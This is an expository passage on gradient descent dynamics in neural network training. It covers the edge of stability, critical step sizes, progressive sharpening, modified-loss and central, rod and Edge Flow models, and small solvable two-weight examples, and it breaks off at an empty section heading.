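Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives a constraint on the curvature from the total fall in the loss. If d is the change in the weights in one step and r is a weighted average of the curvature in the direction of d along that step, the loss changes by exactly −½‖d‖²(2/η − r). Summing over a run from step 0 to step K gives

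Σ ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2[L(θ(0)) − L(θ(K))]

The loss has a lower limit, so the right-hand side cannot exceed a fixed amount. If the sum of ‖d‖² keeps growing, the average of r, weighted by ‖d‖², must therefore approach 2/η. In Litman's example, a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.5, both r and the sharpness levelled off near 2/η = 4.

A run can satisfy the identity without ending at the edge. When a run follows the flow, the squared step lengths ‖d‖² = η²‖∇L‖² sum to only about η times the fall in the loss, so the identity does not force the average curvature close to 2/η. It does so only if the weights keep making long moves without a matching fall in the loss, as they do when they oscillate.

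Newer experiments on larger architectures show the same separation. In the lecture *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (2026), Jeremy Cohen presents a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-10 at step sizes 0.02 and 0.01. Gradient descent followed gradient flow until the edge of stability, then separated from it. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) compares several differential equations with gradient descent on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The equations that hold the sharpness near 2/η stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillating iterates than the one that does not.

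### The critical step size

These observations give a rule for predicting whether a run will reach the edge. The flow's path does not depend on η, so the greatest sharpness along it, λmax, is a single number for a given network, dataset, starting point and stopping time. Gradient descent follows this path until the sharpness equals 2/η. If 2/η is greater than λmax, that never happens. Rearranging gives the condition

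η < 2/λmax

and the right-hand side is the critical step size.

Suppose the sharpness starts at 10 and peaks at 100 on the flow's path. The critical step size is then 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.01, the stability threshold 2/η is 200, so gradient descent should follow the flow to the end. At η = 0.019, the threshold is about 105, so the run should still remain stable, although at the peak each step multiplies the steepest coordinate by −0.9 and the oscillation dies away slowly. At η = 0.04, the threshold is 50, so gradient descent should leave the flow when the sharpness reaches 50. Above η = 0.2, the run is unstable from its first step. If the flow takes 30 units of time to fit the data, a run below the critical step size needs more than 1,500 steps.

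Standard image classifiers take many more steps to train. Cohen and colleagues trained two versions of the VGG convolutional network and a ResNet on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Two of the three networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over a group of examples.

| Network | Sharpness at the start | Greatest sharpness measured | Training accuracy reached by the flow | Steps needed below the threshold | Steps needed with a larger step size |
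|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation | 6.4 | 2,228 | 99% | 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without batch normalisation | 0.64 | 2,462 | 37.1% | 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet with batch normalisation | 1.07 | 761 | 43.2% | 26,923 | 99 (η = 2) |

The last two columns give the number of steps needed to reach the accuracy in the fourth column. The critical step size for the first network is about 0.0009, and training below it takes 50 times as many steps as training at 0.16. Cohen and colleagues stopped the flow early for the other two networks because Runge–Kutta needs shorter steps as the sharpness rises. The peak sharpness of these two networks may therefore be higher than the table shows, which would make their critical step sizes lower.

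The rule assumes that gradient descent stays on the flow's path until sharpness reaches 2/η, but in some networks it left the path earlier. For a fully connected ReLU network, the distance between the two paths grew noticeably from the start of training, and with squared error the sharpness began to level off a little before it reached 2/η. Cohen and colleagues also found that the paths separated early in a small Transformer trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text and in a 20-layer linear network. Sharpness still rose to about 2/η in both, so the edge of stability occurs in more networks than close tracking of the flow.

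Kinks in the loss may explain some of the ReLU cases, although the three networks in the table also use ReLU and tracked the flow up to the threshold. Kinks cannot explain the linear network, whose loss is a polynomial in the weights and therefore smooth, with a unique flow. Its steps must have been too large to track the flow even though the sharpness was below 2/η, perhaps because downward curvature magnified the error from each step.

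Another way to check for agreement with the flow is to train with many step sizes and see whether the curves coincide. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images, with ten optimisers and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. For optimisers with momentum, which add a decaying sum of past gradients to each update, they multiplied the step size by the sum of the decay weights. In the fully connected network, their main focus, the loss and sharpness curves for small steps then almost coincided when plotted against time, whichever optimiser they used, and the choice of optimiser began to matter only near the edge of stability.

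Lee and Lee also report that sharpness fell at the smallest step sizes and conclude that progressive sharpening does not always occur. Part of that result comes from stopping every run after 200,000 steps. At a step size of 10⁻⁷, such a run lasts only 0.02 units of time and covers only the start of the path, where Cohen and colleagues also often saw sharpness dip before rising.

### When sharpening is weak, and what drives it

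If the sharpness rises little along the flow, the critical step size is nearly as large as the largest step that is stable at the start, and staying below it slows training only slightly. Cohen and colleagues compared networks with one to four hidden layers and found that the sharpness rose less in the shallower ones. It also rose less on smaller datasets and easier tasks. When they fitted a network with one hidden layer to 20 points on a polynomial curve, the sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5.

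The effect of width is less clear. With cross-entropy loss, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose less in wide networks than in narrow ones. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) confirmed the effects of depth and dataset size, but its experiments suggest that the effect of width may not hold for squared error.

By the chain rule, the sharpness S changes along the flow at the rate −∇L·∇S, so it rises whenever moving down the loss gradient also increases it. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links this condition to changes in the features a network learns. The identity describes progressive sharpening but does not explain why lowering the loss should raise the sharpness.

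Yoo and colleagues give an explanation for a linear network with one unit per layer. With two layers, the network predicts v(u·x), where u is a vector of weights and v is a single weight. They define the difficulty Q of a dataset, which equals the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. If the two layers start equal in size and near zero, both must grow until v² = √Q. Because v multiplies the gradient with respect to u, a larger v makes the loss steeper. The sharpness at the solution is then at least

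(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q) / N

where N is the number of examples, σ₁ is the largest singular value of the input matrix and d₁ measures how strongly the labels vary along the corresponding direction. A similar upper bound replaces d₁² with the sum of the squared labels.

Suppose two examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). If their labels are 1 and 0, the weight vector (1, 0) fits them, Q is 1 and the final sharpness is 1. If both labels are 1, the network needs a weight of 10 on the second coordinate to make up for the small input, which raises Q to 101 and the sharpness to about 5.1. Real datasets also contain faint patterns that a network has to amplify, and larger datasets contain more of them. Yoo and colleagues found that Q rises with the number of examples in two image datasets and a speech dataset, and that it predicts the degree of sharpening in fully connected networks with nonlinear activations.

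The same formula implies that doubling every label doubles the final sharpness, because Q quadruples. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different solvable model. In that model, the labels affect the final sharpness but not the initial sharpness, so training tends to raise sharpness when the initial weights are small and lower it when they are large. According to the review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), nobody has yet found a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks.

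In Cohen and colleagues' runs, sharpness generally kept rising until the end of training with squared error, but with cross-entropy it usually fell as the network came to classify nearly every training example correctly. With two classes, an example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so growing confidence in correct answers flattens the loss even while the network's outputs become more sensitive to its weights.

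The same factor can raise the sharpness earlier in training. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves this for a small classifier with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, under specific starting conditions. As training brings the margins (scores that are positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones) closer to zero, p moves towards 0.5 and the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. With cross-entropy, therefore, the critical step size depends on the peak sharpness during training, which can be far higher than the sharpness of the finished network.

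### What experiments on small datasets can establish

Most of these comparisons use small datasets because every step of full-batch gradient descent uses every training example, and computing the flow takes many more gradients. *Edge Flow* (2026), for instance, tracks how far gradient descent is from the solutions of two differential equations on 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes.

Small experiments can isolate the effect of the step size because the runs share the same data and starting weights and have no sampling noise. Cohen and colleagues found that each run left the flow's path when the sharpness reached 2/η for that run's step size, which would be an unlikely coincidence if something other than instability had caused the departures. Their results are strong evidence that the flow does not approximate full-batch gradient descent for the whole of training at the step sizes that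 make training fast.

The numerical results transfer less well to larger datasets and small-minibatch training. Because sharpness rises more on larger datasets, a critical step size measured on 5,000 images is probably too large for all 50,000. In their runs on the full dataset, Cohen and colleagues still estimated the sharpness from 5,000 examples to save computation. Small-minibatch training can keep the sharpness well below 2/η, so the full-batch rule does not predict when those runs depart from gradient flow.

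When the distance between the weights is nearly zero, the two networks make nearly the same predictions, so agreement before the edge of stability extends to new data. Once the runs separate, the distance is a poor guide to test error. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs. Measuring the effect on generalisation requires training to the end at many step sizes, comparing the finished networks, and checking whether they change at the critical step size.

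## Differential equations that keep the step size

Gradient flow cannot describe a run after the sharpness reaches 2/η, because η does not appear in its equation. Several newer differential equations include the step size. Some add small corrections to the flow's velocity and work only while η is small compared with 1/λ, where λ is the curvature. Others describe the average path, rather than each iterate, of a run that is already oscillating at the edge of stability.

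### The modified loss

Each step of gradient descent leaves the flow's curve, but some other smooth curve may pass through the iterates. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, finds the velocity that would produce that curve. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, derive the general formula, and for gradient descent the calculation is short. Let the unknown velocity be −∇L + ηV, where V is the correction. A Taylor expansion puts the solution after time η at

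θ − η∇L + η²V + ½η²H∇L + …

Gradient descent lands at θ − η∇L, so the two η² terms have to cancel, which gives V = −½H∇L. By the chain rule, the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the corrected flow is

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½ηH∇L = −∇[L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²]

Barrett and Dherin published this modified loss in 2021. To this order of accuracy, gradient descent on L behaves like gradient flow on L plus a penalty on large gradients, and the penalty grows with the step size. Using the modified flow reduces the error of a single step from order η² to order η³, and the error over a fixed time from order η to order η².

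For the quadratic loss ½λθ², the modified loss is ½(λ + ½ηλ²)θ². With λ = 10 and η = 0.01, θ decays at rate 10.5 under gradient flow on the modified loss (the corrected flow), 10 under the uncorrected flow, and −log(0.9)/0.01 ≈ 10.54 under gradient descent. After ten steps from θ = 1, gradient descent reaches 0.349, the corrected flow 0.350 and the uncorrected flow 0.368.

The correction also works where the loss curves downwards. On the ridge −½θ², gradient descent with η = 0.01 reached 2.096 at time 10, while the flow reached 2.203. The corrected flow escapes at a rate of 0.995 instead of 1 and reaches 2.095. It changes the velocity at every point of the path, so it includes the growth of earlier errors, which the sum of single-step errors leaves out.

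### Higher orders and the principal flow

Miyagawa's 2022 paper, the source of that sum of single-step errors, also derives a "counter term", which is added to the flow to cancel its discretisation error. The leading part is ½ηH∇L again, and the next is

η²(⅓H²∇L + (1/12)∇³L[∇L, ∇L])

where ∇³L[∇L, ∇L] is the third derivative of the loss applied twice to the gradient. On the quadratic, the extra part raises the decay rate from 10.5 to 10.533. In general, however, this part is not the gradient of any function, so the picture of a modified loss holds only for the leading correction.

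Rosca and colleagues took a different route in 2023. They kept every term made only of powers of the Hessian and dropped those with third or higher derivatives. The remaining series adds up to a logarithm, and the result, which they named the principal flow, is

dθ/dt = Σᵢ [log(1 − ηλᵢ)/(ηλᵢ)] (uᵢ·∇L) uᵢ

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian. For small ηλᵢ the bracket is close to −1, which gives back gradient flow. On a quadratic loss, the principal flow passes through every iterate exactly.

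The logarithm also shows where this approach breaks down. The next table gives the factor by which one step, or the same amount of flow time, multiplies θ on the quadratic with λ = 10.

| Step size η | ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss | With the next term as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
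| 0.15 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.0006 |

When ηλ is below 1, each added term brings the flow closer to gradient descent. When ηλ is above 1, gradient descent changes sign at every step, and the added terms never reproduce this. The series for −log(1 − ηλ) is ηλ + (ηλ)²/2 + (ηλ)³/3 + …, so each term only speeds up the decay towards zero. At η = 0.21, gradient descent diverges, but gradient flow on the modified loss converges faster than it does on the original loss.

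Regis and Chewi point out that the trouble lies deeper than a series that fails to converge. When ηλ exceeds 1, gradient descent crosses the minimum at every step. A smooth flow in one dimension cannot do so, because its velocity at the minimum is zero and it would have to stop there. The exact formula gets round this with complex numbers:

log(1 − ηλ) = log(ηλ − 1) + iπ

The imaginary part iπ rotates θ by half a turn per step, which flips its sign. Halfway through the first step at η = 0.15, the parameter that started at 1 has the value 0.71i. The real part, log(ηλ − 1), is negative for ηλ between 1 and 2 and positive above 2, so the principal flow reproduces the stability threshold. But when ηλ > 1 its path runs through complex parameter values, which make no sense for a ReLU network because each unit has to compare its input with zero.

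The expansion therefore fails at a sharpness of 1/η, half the stability threshold, yet Cohen and colleagues found that many networks track ordinary gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η. Between 1/η and 2/η, the steep coordinates overshoot the minimum but still get closer to it at every step. They therefore stay near the minimum and add little to the distance from the flow. Most of the movement is in the flatter directions, where ηλ is small.

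### What the gradient penalty was thought to imply for test error

Barrett and Dherin argued that the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² steers training towards flat minima. In their experiments, these minima had low test error and were robust to random changes in the weights. They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which let them vary its strength separately from the step size. On this account, the finite steps of gradient descent act as a regulariser that helps networks generalise, and gradient flow omits this effect.

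At an interpolating solution that minimises the loss, the gradient is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero too. The modified loss therefore has the same interpolating solutions as L and the same value at all of them. The penalty can affect which one a run reaches only by changing the run's path.

Where the formula is accurate, the correction is usually small. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the leading correction changes the speed by a fraction ηλ/2, which is 0.5 per cent when η = 0.01 and λ = 1. It reaches 50 per cent at ηλ = 1, where the series stops converging. A step size that changes test error noticeably therefore likely puts some directions outside the formula's range, and an experiment at that step size cannot confirm that the penalty caused the change. Even where the penalty leads to a flatter solution, whether that solution predicts new data better depends on the data,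 as with any other implicit bias.

### Self-stabilisation

At the edge of stability, the steepest coordinate grows but training does not diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee explained this in 2023 with an effect they called self-stabilisation.

In a valley whose walls get steeper in one direction along its floor, a run that bounces between the walls spends its time above the floor, where the ground also slopes down towards the wider, flatter part of the valley. The sideways pushes from the two walls cancel, while the pushes towards the flatter part add up.

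To make this exact, place two consecutive iterates at θ̄ + xu and θ̄ − xu, where θ̄ is their midpoint, u is the Hessian's top eigenvector and x is the size of the oscillation. In the average of the two gradients, the terms ±xHu cancel. What remains is

∇L(θ̄) + ½x²∇S(θ̄) + …

where S is the sharpness. The midpoint therefore moves as if the loss contained an extra term ½x²S, and the larger the oscillation, the harder it pushes towards lower sharpness. The oscillation itself changes size by a factor of ηS − 1 per step, as on a quadratic, so it grows while S is above 2/η and shrinks while S is below.

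These two effects form a loop. Progressive sharpening lifts S above 2/η, so the oscillation grows. Once the oscillation is large enough, it lowers S faster than progressive sharpening raises it, and S falls below 2/η. The oscillation then dies down, and S starts to rise again. The loop requires S to vary with the parameters. On a quadratic, ∇S is zero, so the oscillation cannot lower S. This is why the runs that Cohen and colleagues continued on a quadratic approximation diverged while those on the real loss did not.

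### The central flow

The central flow of Cohen, Damian and colleagues describes the path of the midpoint and averages over the loop as well as over the individual bounces. Their equation replaces x² with an average value σ²:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ²∇S(θ)

While S is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is gradient flow. When S reaches 2/η, σ² takes whatever value keeps it there. By the chain rule, S changes at the rate −∇L·∇S − ½σ²‖∇S‖², and setting this to zero gives

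σ² = −2 ∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator of σ² contains −∇L·∇S, the rate of progressive sharpening under gradient flow. If this rate turns negative, the sharpness falls, σ² returns to zero and the run leaves the edge of stability. Substituting σ² into the equation removes the component of −∇L that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where S ≤ 2/η, and it moves along the boundary when −∇L points out of the region. The loss never rises along this flow, because the remaining part of −∇L still points downhill.

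The actual iterates sit on the valley's walls, so their loss is higher than the loss at the centre. The average excess is ½Sσ², which equals σ²/η at the edge. Adding this excess to L(θ) predicts the smoothed training loss with no fitted constants.

When several Hessian eigenvalues reach 2/η, the covariance matrix Σ of the oscillations replaces σ². Σ must be zero outside the directions at the threshold, and it must keep all the eigenvalues in those directions from rising further. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* shows that these conditions amount to choosing, among all oscillations confined to those directions, the one under which the centre moves most slowly.

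*Edge Flow* tests the central flow from the start of training in one experiment, using a convolutional network with 544,000 parameters trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 2,000 steps at η = 0.02. The central flow predicted the training loss and the moving average of the squared gradient norm well, but it missed the behaviour just after the sharpness first reached 2/η. Under gradient descent, the sharpness overshot this threshold and then oscillated around it with shrinking amplitude. Under the central flow, it stayed exactly at the threshold because the flow averages over these oscillations.

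### Berthier's worked example

The step from gradient descent to the central flow was at first an informal one, and it was unclear in what limit it might be exact. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposes such a limit and illustrates it with a loss of two parameters:

f(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y)

Here ε is a small positive number. The valley floor lies along x = 0, where the sharpness equals y. The term −εy pulls the parameters along the floor towards larger y, so the sharpness rises as the loss falls, which is progressive sharpening in its simplest form.

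Under gradient flow, x settles near ε/y, which is almost zero. The height then rises forever at nearly ε per unit of time, and the loss falls without limit.

Gradient descent with η = 0.3 has a stability threshold of 2/0.3 = 6.67. Its update for y is

y(k+1) = y(k) + 0.3ε − 0.15x(k)²

Below the threshold, x is tiny and y climbs by about 0.3ε per step, as it does under the flow. Above it, x starts to grow, and once x² exceeds 2ε, the update lowers y. In Berthier's experiments, y fluctuates around 6.67 and then settles there. If y stays bounded, the increments 0.3ε − 0.15x² must average to zero over a long run, so the mean of x² is 2ε. The central flow's formula for σ² gives the same value.

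With ε = 0.01, the iterates settle into a cycle in which x alternates between about 0.138 and −0.144 while y stays at about 6.68. Gradient flow would raise y by another 3 over the next thousand steps. The mean loss on this cycle is about 0.067 higher than on the valley floor at the same y, which matches σ²/η.

The motion here has three timescales. The sign of x flips at every step. The small swings of y around the threshold have a period of about 148 steps, which grows as 1/√ε. The drift along the valley takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. These timescales separate as ε shrinks, and Berthier's expansion treats them as independent variables. Its leading term is the central flow, and the next term, of size √ε, contains the oscillation and the self-stabilisation loop.

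The step size stays fixed at 0.3 in this limit, whereas gradient flow arises when the step size goes to zero on a fixed loss. Berthier gives an equivalent form of the limit. If f = g + εh, where g is the valley and h the gentle slope along it, then gradient descent on f with step size η produces the same iterates as gradient descent on g/ε + h with step size εη. In the second form the step size goes to zero, but the sharpness grows in proportion to 1/ε, so their product stays the same. In the gradient flow limit the product goes to zero, so the run can never reach the edge of stability.

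The example carries over only partly, because its behaviour depends on the cubic term ½x³ and on having only one eigenvalue at the edge. Berthier calculates that if the cubic term's coefficient is multiplied by ζ, the swings of the loop die away when ζ² is greater than 2/9 and grow when it is smaller. In real networks with one eigenvalue at the edge, the swings always seem to die away, and nobody has explained which property of the loss is responsible. With two or more eigenvalues at the edge, the equations generally have no steady state, and the fluctuations persist in both toy models and networks.

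The other feature is the term −εx, which keeps x slightly away from zero. Without it, x shrinks exponentially during the stable phase. The oscillation then starts from almost nothing when y passes 6.67, and y rises well past that threshold while the oscillation grows. In Berthier's run with ε = 0.03, the correction was so large that the run diverged. The central flow thus fails unless something keeps disturbing the steep direction.

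In neural networks, rounding error can supply that disturbance. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* compares gradient descent runs from the same starting weights in single and double precision. During the stable phase, the oscillation in the steepest direction was about 10⁻⁸ in single precision and roughly eight orders of magnitude smaller in double precision. After crossing 2/η, the sharpness took longer to come back down in the double-precision run, but both runs ended with oscillations of the same size.

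### Rod flow and Edge Flow

The central flow averages over the self-stabilisation loop, so it cannot reproduce the overshoot in sharpness or the accompanying spikes in loss. Two other models average only over the flip from one step to the next.

Rod flow treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint θ̄ and half-length vector δ. Regis and Chewi start from the exact identity that the midpoint moves by −η times the average of the gradients at the two ends. Because δ flips sign at every step, their original version, from February 2026, follows the matrix δδᵀ instead, in which the sign cancels. They could start it only after a run had settled at the edge because, as the appendix of *Edge Flow* shows, starting earlier let the sharpness drift far above 2/η, much as gradient flow does. This happens because δ includes ordinary downhill movement as well as oscillation.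 Before the edge, downhill movement dominates, so the rod's length is nearly constant and unrelated to instability, and it does not grow when the sharpness crosses 2/η.

The November 2026 version in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* removes the downhill part. With g₊ and g₋ for the gradients at θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ, its equations are

dθ̄/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋)

dδ/dt = ½(g₊ − g₋) − (2/η)δ

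On a quadratic with curvature λ, the half-difference of the gradients is λδ, so δ changes at the rate (λ − 2/η)δ and grows only when λ exceeds the stability threshold 2/η.

These equations come from a function that Litman introduced, the edge coupling:

L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Setting the function's derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), and setting its derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives θ = θ′ − η∇L(θ′). Both conditions hold together only where gradient descent is at a fixed point or repeats a two-step cycle, as in Berthier's example. Rod flow moves the midpoint downhill on half this function and the half-length δ uphill. The central flow results from replacing δδᵀ with a general covariance matrix, the loss with its quadratic approximation, and the uphill motion with an exact maximum.

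As expected, the two models agree after averaging. In a network with two eigenvalues at the threshold, the rod points in one direction at a time but swings between the two steep directions. Averaged over 250 steps, its matrix δδᵀ nearly matched the central flow's Σ. The normalised distance between the two matrices, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for the average.

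The Edge Flow model represents the direction and size of the oscillation separately. The centre moves as in rod flow, the direction u turns towards the Hessian's top eigenvector, and the size x follows dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x. If x is zero, the model reduces to gradient flow. Each numerical step requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, whereas the central flow requires finding the top eigenvectors and solving a small optimisation problem.

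Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot and ringing of the sharpness in a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each trained on 1,000 images. It also tracked each network's outputs on a fixed test image, so in these runs a differential equation predicted how a network trained by gradient descent would behave on new data. This agreement does not show whether training at the edge of stability improves test error.

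Smooth models can, however, be more stable than gradient descent. In a test on a small fully connected network in *Edge Flow*, solving the equations with eight short numerical steps per step of gradient descent, instead of one, shrank the loss spikes at the onset of the edge of stability. In a separate test at η = 0.4, the model trained stably with four short steps per step of gradient descent, while gradient descent diverged within a few steps. The paper suggests that finer steps could prevent spikes in practice, which may be useful, but at η = 0.4 the differential equation no longer describes gradient descent. Regis and Chewi raise a related limit, which is that in large networks the gradient norm occasionally jumps by orders of magnitude, too abruptly for any differential equation to follow.

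### How closely the models track real runs

The November 2026 paper compares these models on the fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks mentioned earlier, which have between 30,000 and 157,000 parameters and were trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images without minibatches. Each differential equation starts from gradient descent's position 1,000 steps before the sharpness reaches its threshold and runs until 3,000 steps after. For the transformer, these numbers are 500 and 1,500. The error is the distance from the model's centre to the midpoint of the actual iterates.

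The baseline in these comparisons is the "stable flow", which replaces the change per step in an optimiser's update rule with a time derivative. For gradient descent, this is ordinary gradient flow with time counted in steps. For Adam and other optimisers with memory, the flow also tracks running averages of past gradients, so it is not simply gradient flow on the loss. It is called stable because it follows the optimiser's iterates below the stability threshold, but beyond that point the sharpness along the flow keeps rising.

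The following table shows how many times closer each model stayed to the iterates than the stable flow did. RMSProp is an optimiser that scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients.

| Optimiser and loss | Network | Rod flow | Central flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, squared error | All three | More than 10 | More than 10 |
| Adam, squared error | Fully connected, transformer | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |
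| Adam, squared error | Convolutional | About 6 | About 6 |
| Gradient descent, cross-entropy | Fully connected | 20 | About 2 |
| RMSProp, cross-entropy | Fully connected | More than 50 | More than 50 |

With gradient descent and squared error, rod flow stayed three to four times closer to gradient descent than the next-best model on the fully connected and convolutional networks. On the transformer, the central flow was slightly more accurate, and the errors of all five models that hold the sharpness at the threshold were within a factor of two of one another. With Adam, the central flow's error was only 10 to 40 per cent larger than rod flow's. The figure for Adam on the convolutional network was low partly because the sharpness in that run levelled off just below the threshold, which reduced the stable flow's error.

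The central flow's result with cross-entropy was probably weak because training was only briefly at the edge of stability. The sharpness fell back below 2/η after about 1,000 steps, so the transient that the central flow averages away made up much of the run.

Accuracy also declines as more directions become unstable. In a longer run of the fully connected network, the models' error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did. Even then, both rod flow and the central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the iterates than the stable flow did.

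These ratios measure how much better each model is than gradient flow near the edge, but not the error that builds up over a whole run, because each model starts from a point that gradient descent has already reached. Independent evidence is less favourable to rod flow and Edge Flow. Berthier compared the February rod flow, Edge Flow and a related model with the central flow on the two-parameter example, and judged that their loops are often the wrong size or out of step with the real ones, so that they improve only slightly on the simpler central flow.

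Whichever model is best, they all show that a differential equation can describe the average path of gradient descent at the edge of stability, even when large steps make the path itself jagged, provided that the equation contains the step size η. Solving gradient flow more accurately does not achieve this, because sharpness keeps rising along the exact flow after it has stopped rising under gradient descent.

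### Which of these results are proved

For a smooth loss and a fixed length of time, standard results for Euler's method show that gradient flow on the modified loss follows gradient descent with an error of order η². The constant can grow exponentially with time, as with gradient flow on the original loss. The principal flow is exact on quadratics and approximate elsewhere.

The models of the edge have no such guarantee for neural networks. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the central flow heuristically, using a cubic approximation of the loss and an informal notion of local averaging. They required the sharpness to stay at or below 2/η because it had done so in experiments. Berthier's derivation matches terms of equal order in ε without proving that the series converges or bounding the remainder. It also assumes that the leading term never exceeds the stability threshold, and the version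 of the example without −εx shows that this assumption can fail.

Rod flow starts from exact identities, but turning them into differential equations requires the midpoint and the oscillation to vary smoothly. The edge coupling identifies the two-step cycles exactly, but moving downhill in one variable and uphill in the other is a modelling choice. *Edge Flow* describes its derivation as an intuitive one that drops higher-order terms, and says it would not apply to quadratic losses.

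Elkabetz and Cohen, among others, have proved bounds on the distance between gradient flow and gradient descent, but only for step sizes far smaller than anyone uses. Models of the edge of stability stay close to gradient descent at ordinary step sizes in full-batch runs on a few thousand images, but nobody has yet proved a bound on their distance from it.

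## Solvable models in which the step size changes the solution

In a few very small models, a short calculation shows where gradient flow and gradient descent each end, and whether the difference affects predictions on new data.

### Two multiplied weights

The smallest network with more than one layer has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function. If the weights are x and y and the single training example has input 1 and target 1, the network predicts xy and the loss is

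L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

Let the error be r = xy − 1. The gradient is (ry, rx), so under the flow dx/dt = −ry and dy/dt = −rx. Both x² and y² change at the rate −2rxy, so their difference x² − y² stays constant. This is the balance law for linear networks in the case of one weight per layer.

The exact fits form the curve xy = 1, and the conserved difference x² − y² determines which of them the flow reaches. Starting from (4, 0.1), where the difference is 15.99, the flow ends near (4.01, 0.25). The sharpness at any exact fit equals x² + y², the squared length of the weight vector, which is 16.1 at the flow's endpoint and 2 at the flattest solution, (1, 1). Gradient descent with η above 2/16.1, or about 0.124, therefore cannot settle at the flow's endpoint.

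Below 0.124 it does not reach quite the same point either. When a gradient descent step updates x² − y², the terms of order η cancel, as they do under the flow, but the terms of order η² remain:

new (x² − y²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (x² − y²)

Each step therefore makes the two weights more equal in size, unless the error r is larger than √2/η. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) analyses this model with any number of hidden units and shows that the imbalance of every unit shrinks by the same factor. As long as ηr stays small, the final imbalance is about exp(−η²Σr²) times the initial one, summed over all steps. Gradient descent thus ends at a flatter solution with a smaller norm than gradient flow does, though almost never at a perfectly balanced one.

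The size of the effect depends strongly on η. These are the results of runs from (4, 0.1):

| Step size | Endpoint | Final sharpness | Steps until the loss is below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (4.01, 0.25) | 16.11 | |
| 0.01 | (4.01, 0.25) | 16.11 | 35 |
| 0.1 | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.02 | 12 |
| 0.12 | (3.95, 0.25) | 15.65 | about 50 |
| 0.15 | (3.05, 0.33) | 9.44 | 16 |

Up to η = 0.1, the flow predicts the endpoint to within 1 per cent. At η = 0.15, the run starts with sharpness above the stability threshold of 13.3. The error changes sign at every step and grows, and the loss rises from 0.18 to 2.65 in five steps. Errors this large shrink the imbalance by 12 per cent per step, which lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies out and the run ends well below the threshold. Beneventano and Woodworth cite an earlier proof by Wang and colleagues that gradient descent on this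 loss converges from almost every start at step sizes up to about 4 divided by the sharpness, twice the classical limit.

The flatter solution usually costs time. The imbalance shrinks only while there is still an error, so a run that fits the data quickly has little opportunity to become balanced. Between η = 0.1 and η = 0.12, the final sharpness falls by 2 per cent while the number of steps quadruples, because the steep direction overshoots almost as far as it started and the oscillation dies away slowly. Beneventano and Woodworth prove that for step sizes below

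2/√((x² + y²)² + 4)

evaluated at the starting weights, the loss eventually falls by at least a constant factor per step. Their bound on the number of steps grows as η approaches this limit, which is 0.124 in the example.

Balance can slow training in a second way. Each step multiplies the error by roughly 1 − η(x² + y²), and x² + y² is never smaller than the imbalance. A large imbalance therefore keeps the weights away from the origin, where the gradient vanishes. If a run loses its imbalance early, the weights can move closer to the origin and training can slow. Beneventano and Woodworth describe the trade-off between speed and flatness as a general tendency. The run at η = 0.15 is an exception, since it is both flatter and faster than the run at 0.12.

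Training fits the data in all these runs, as gradient flow predicts, but at large step sizes the norm and sharpness of the solution differ from the flow's predictions. This difference doesn't affect test error, because every solution has xy = 1 and computes the same function. Beneventano and Woodworth suggest that the extra flatness may help larger models generalise, but their model can't be used to test this.

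### A predictor with squared weights

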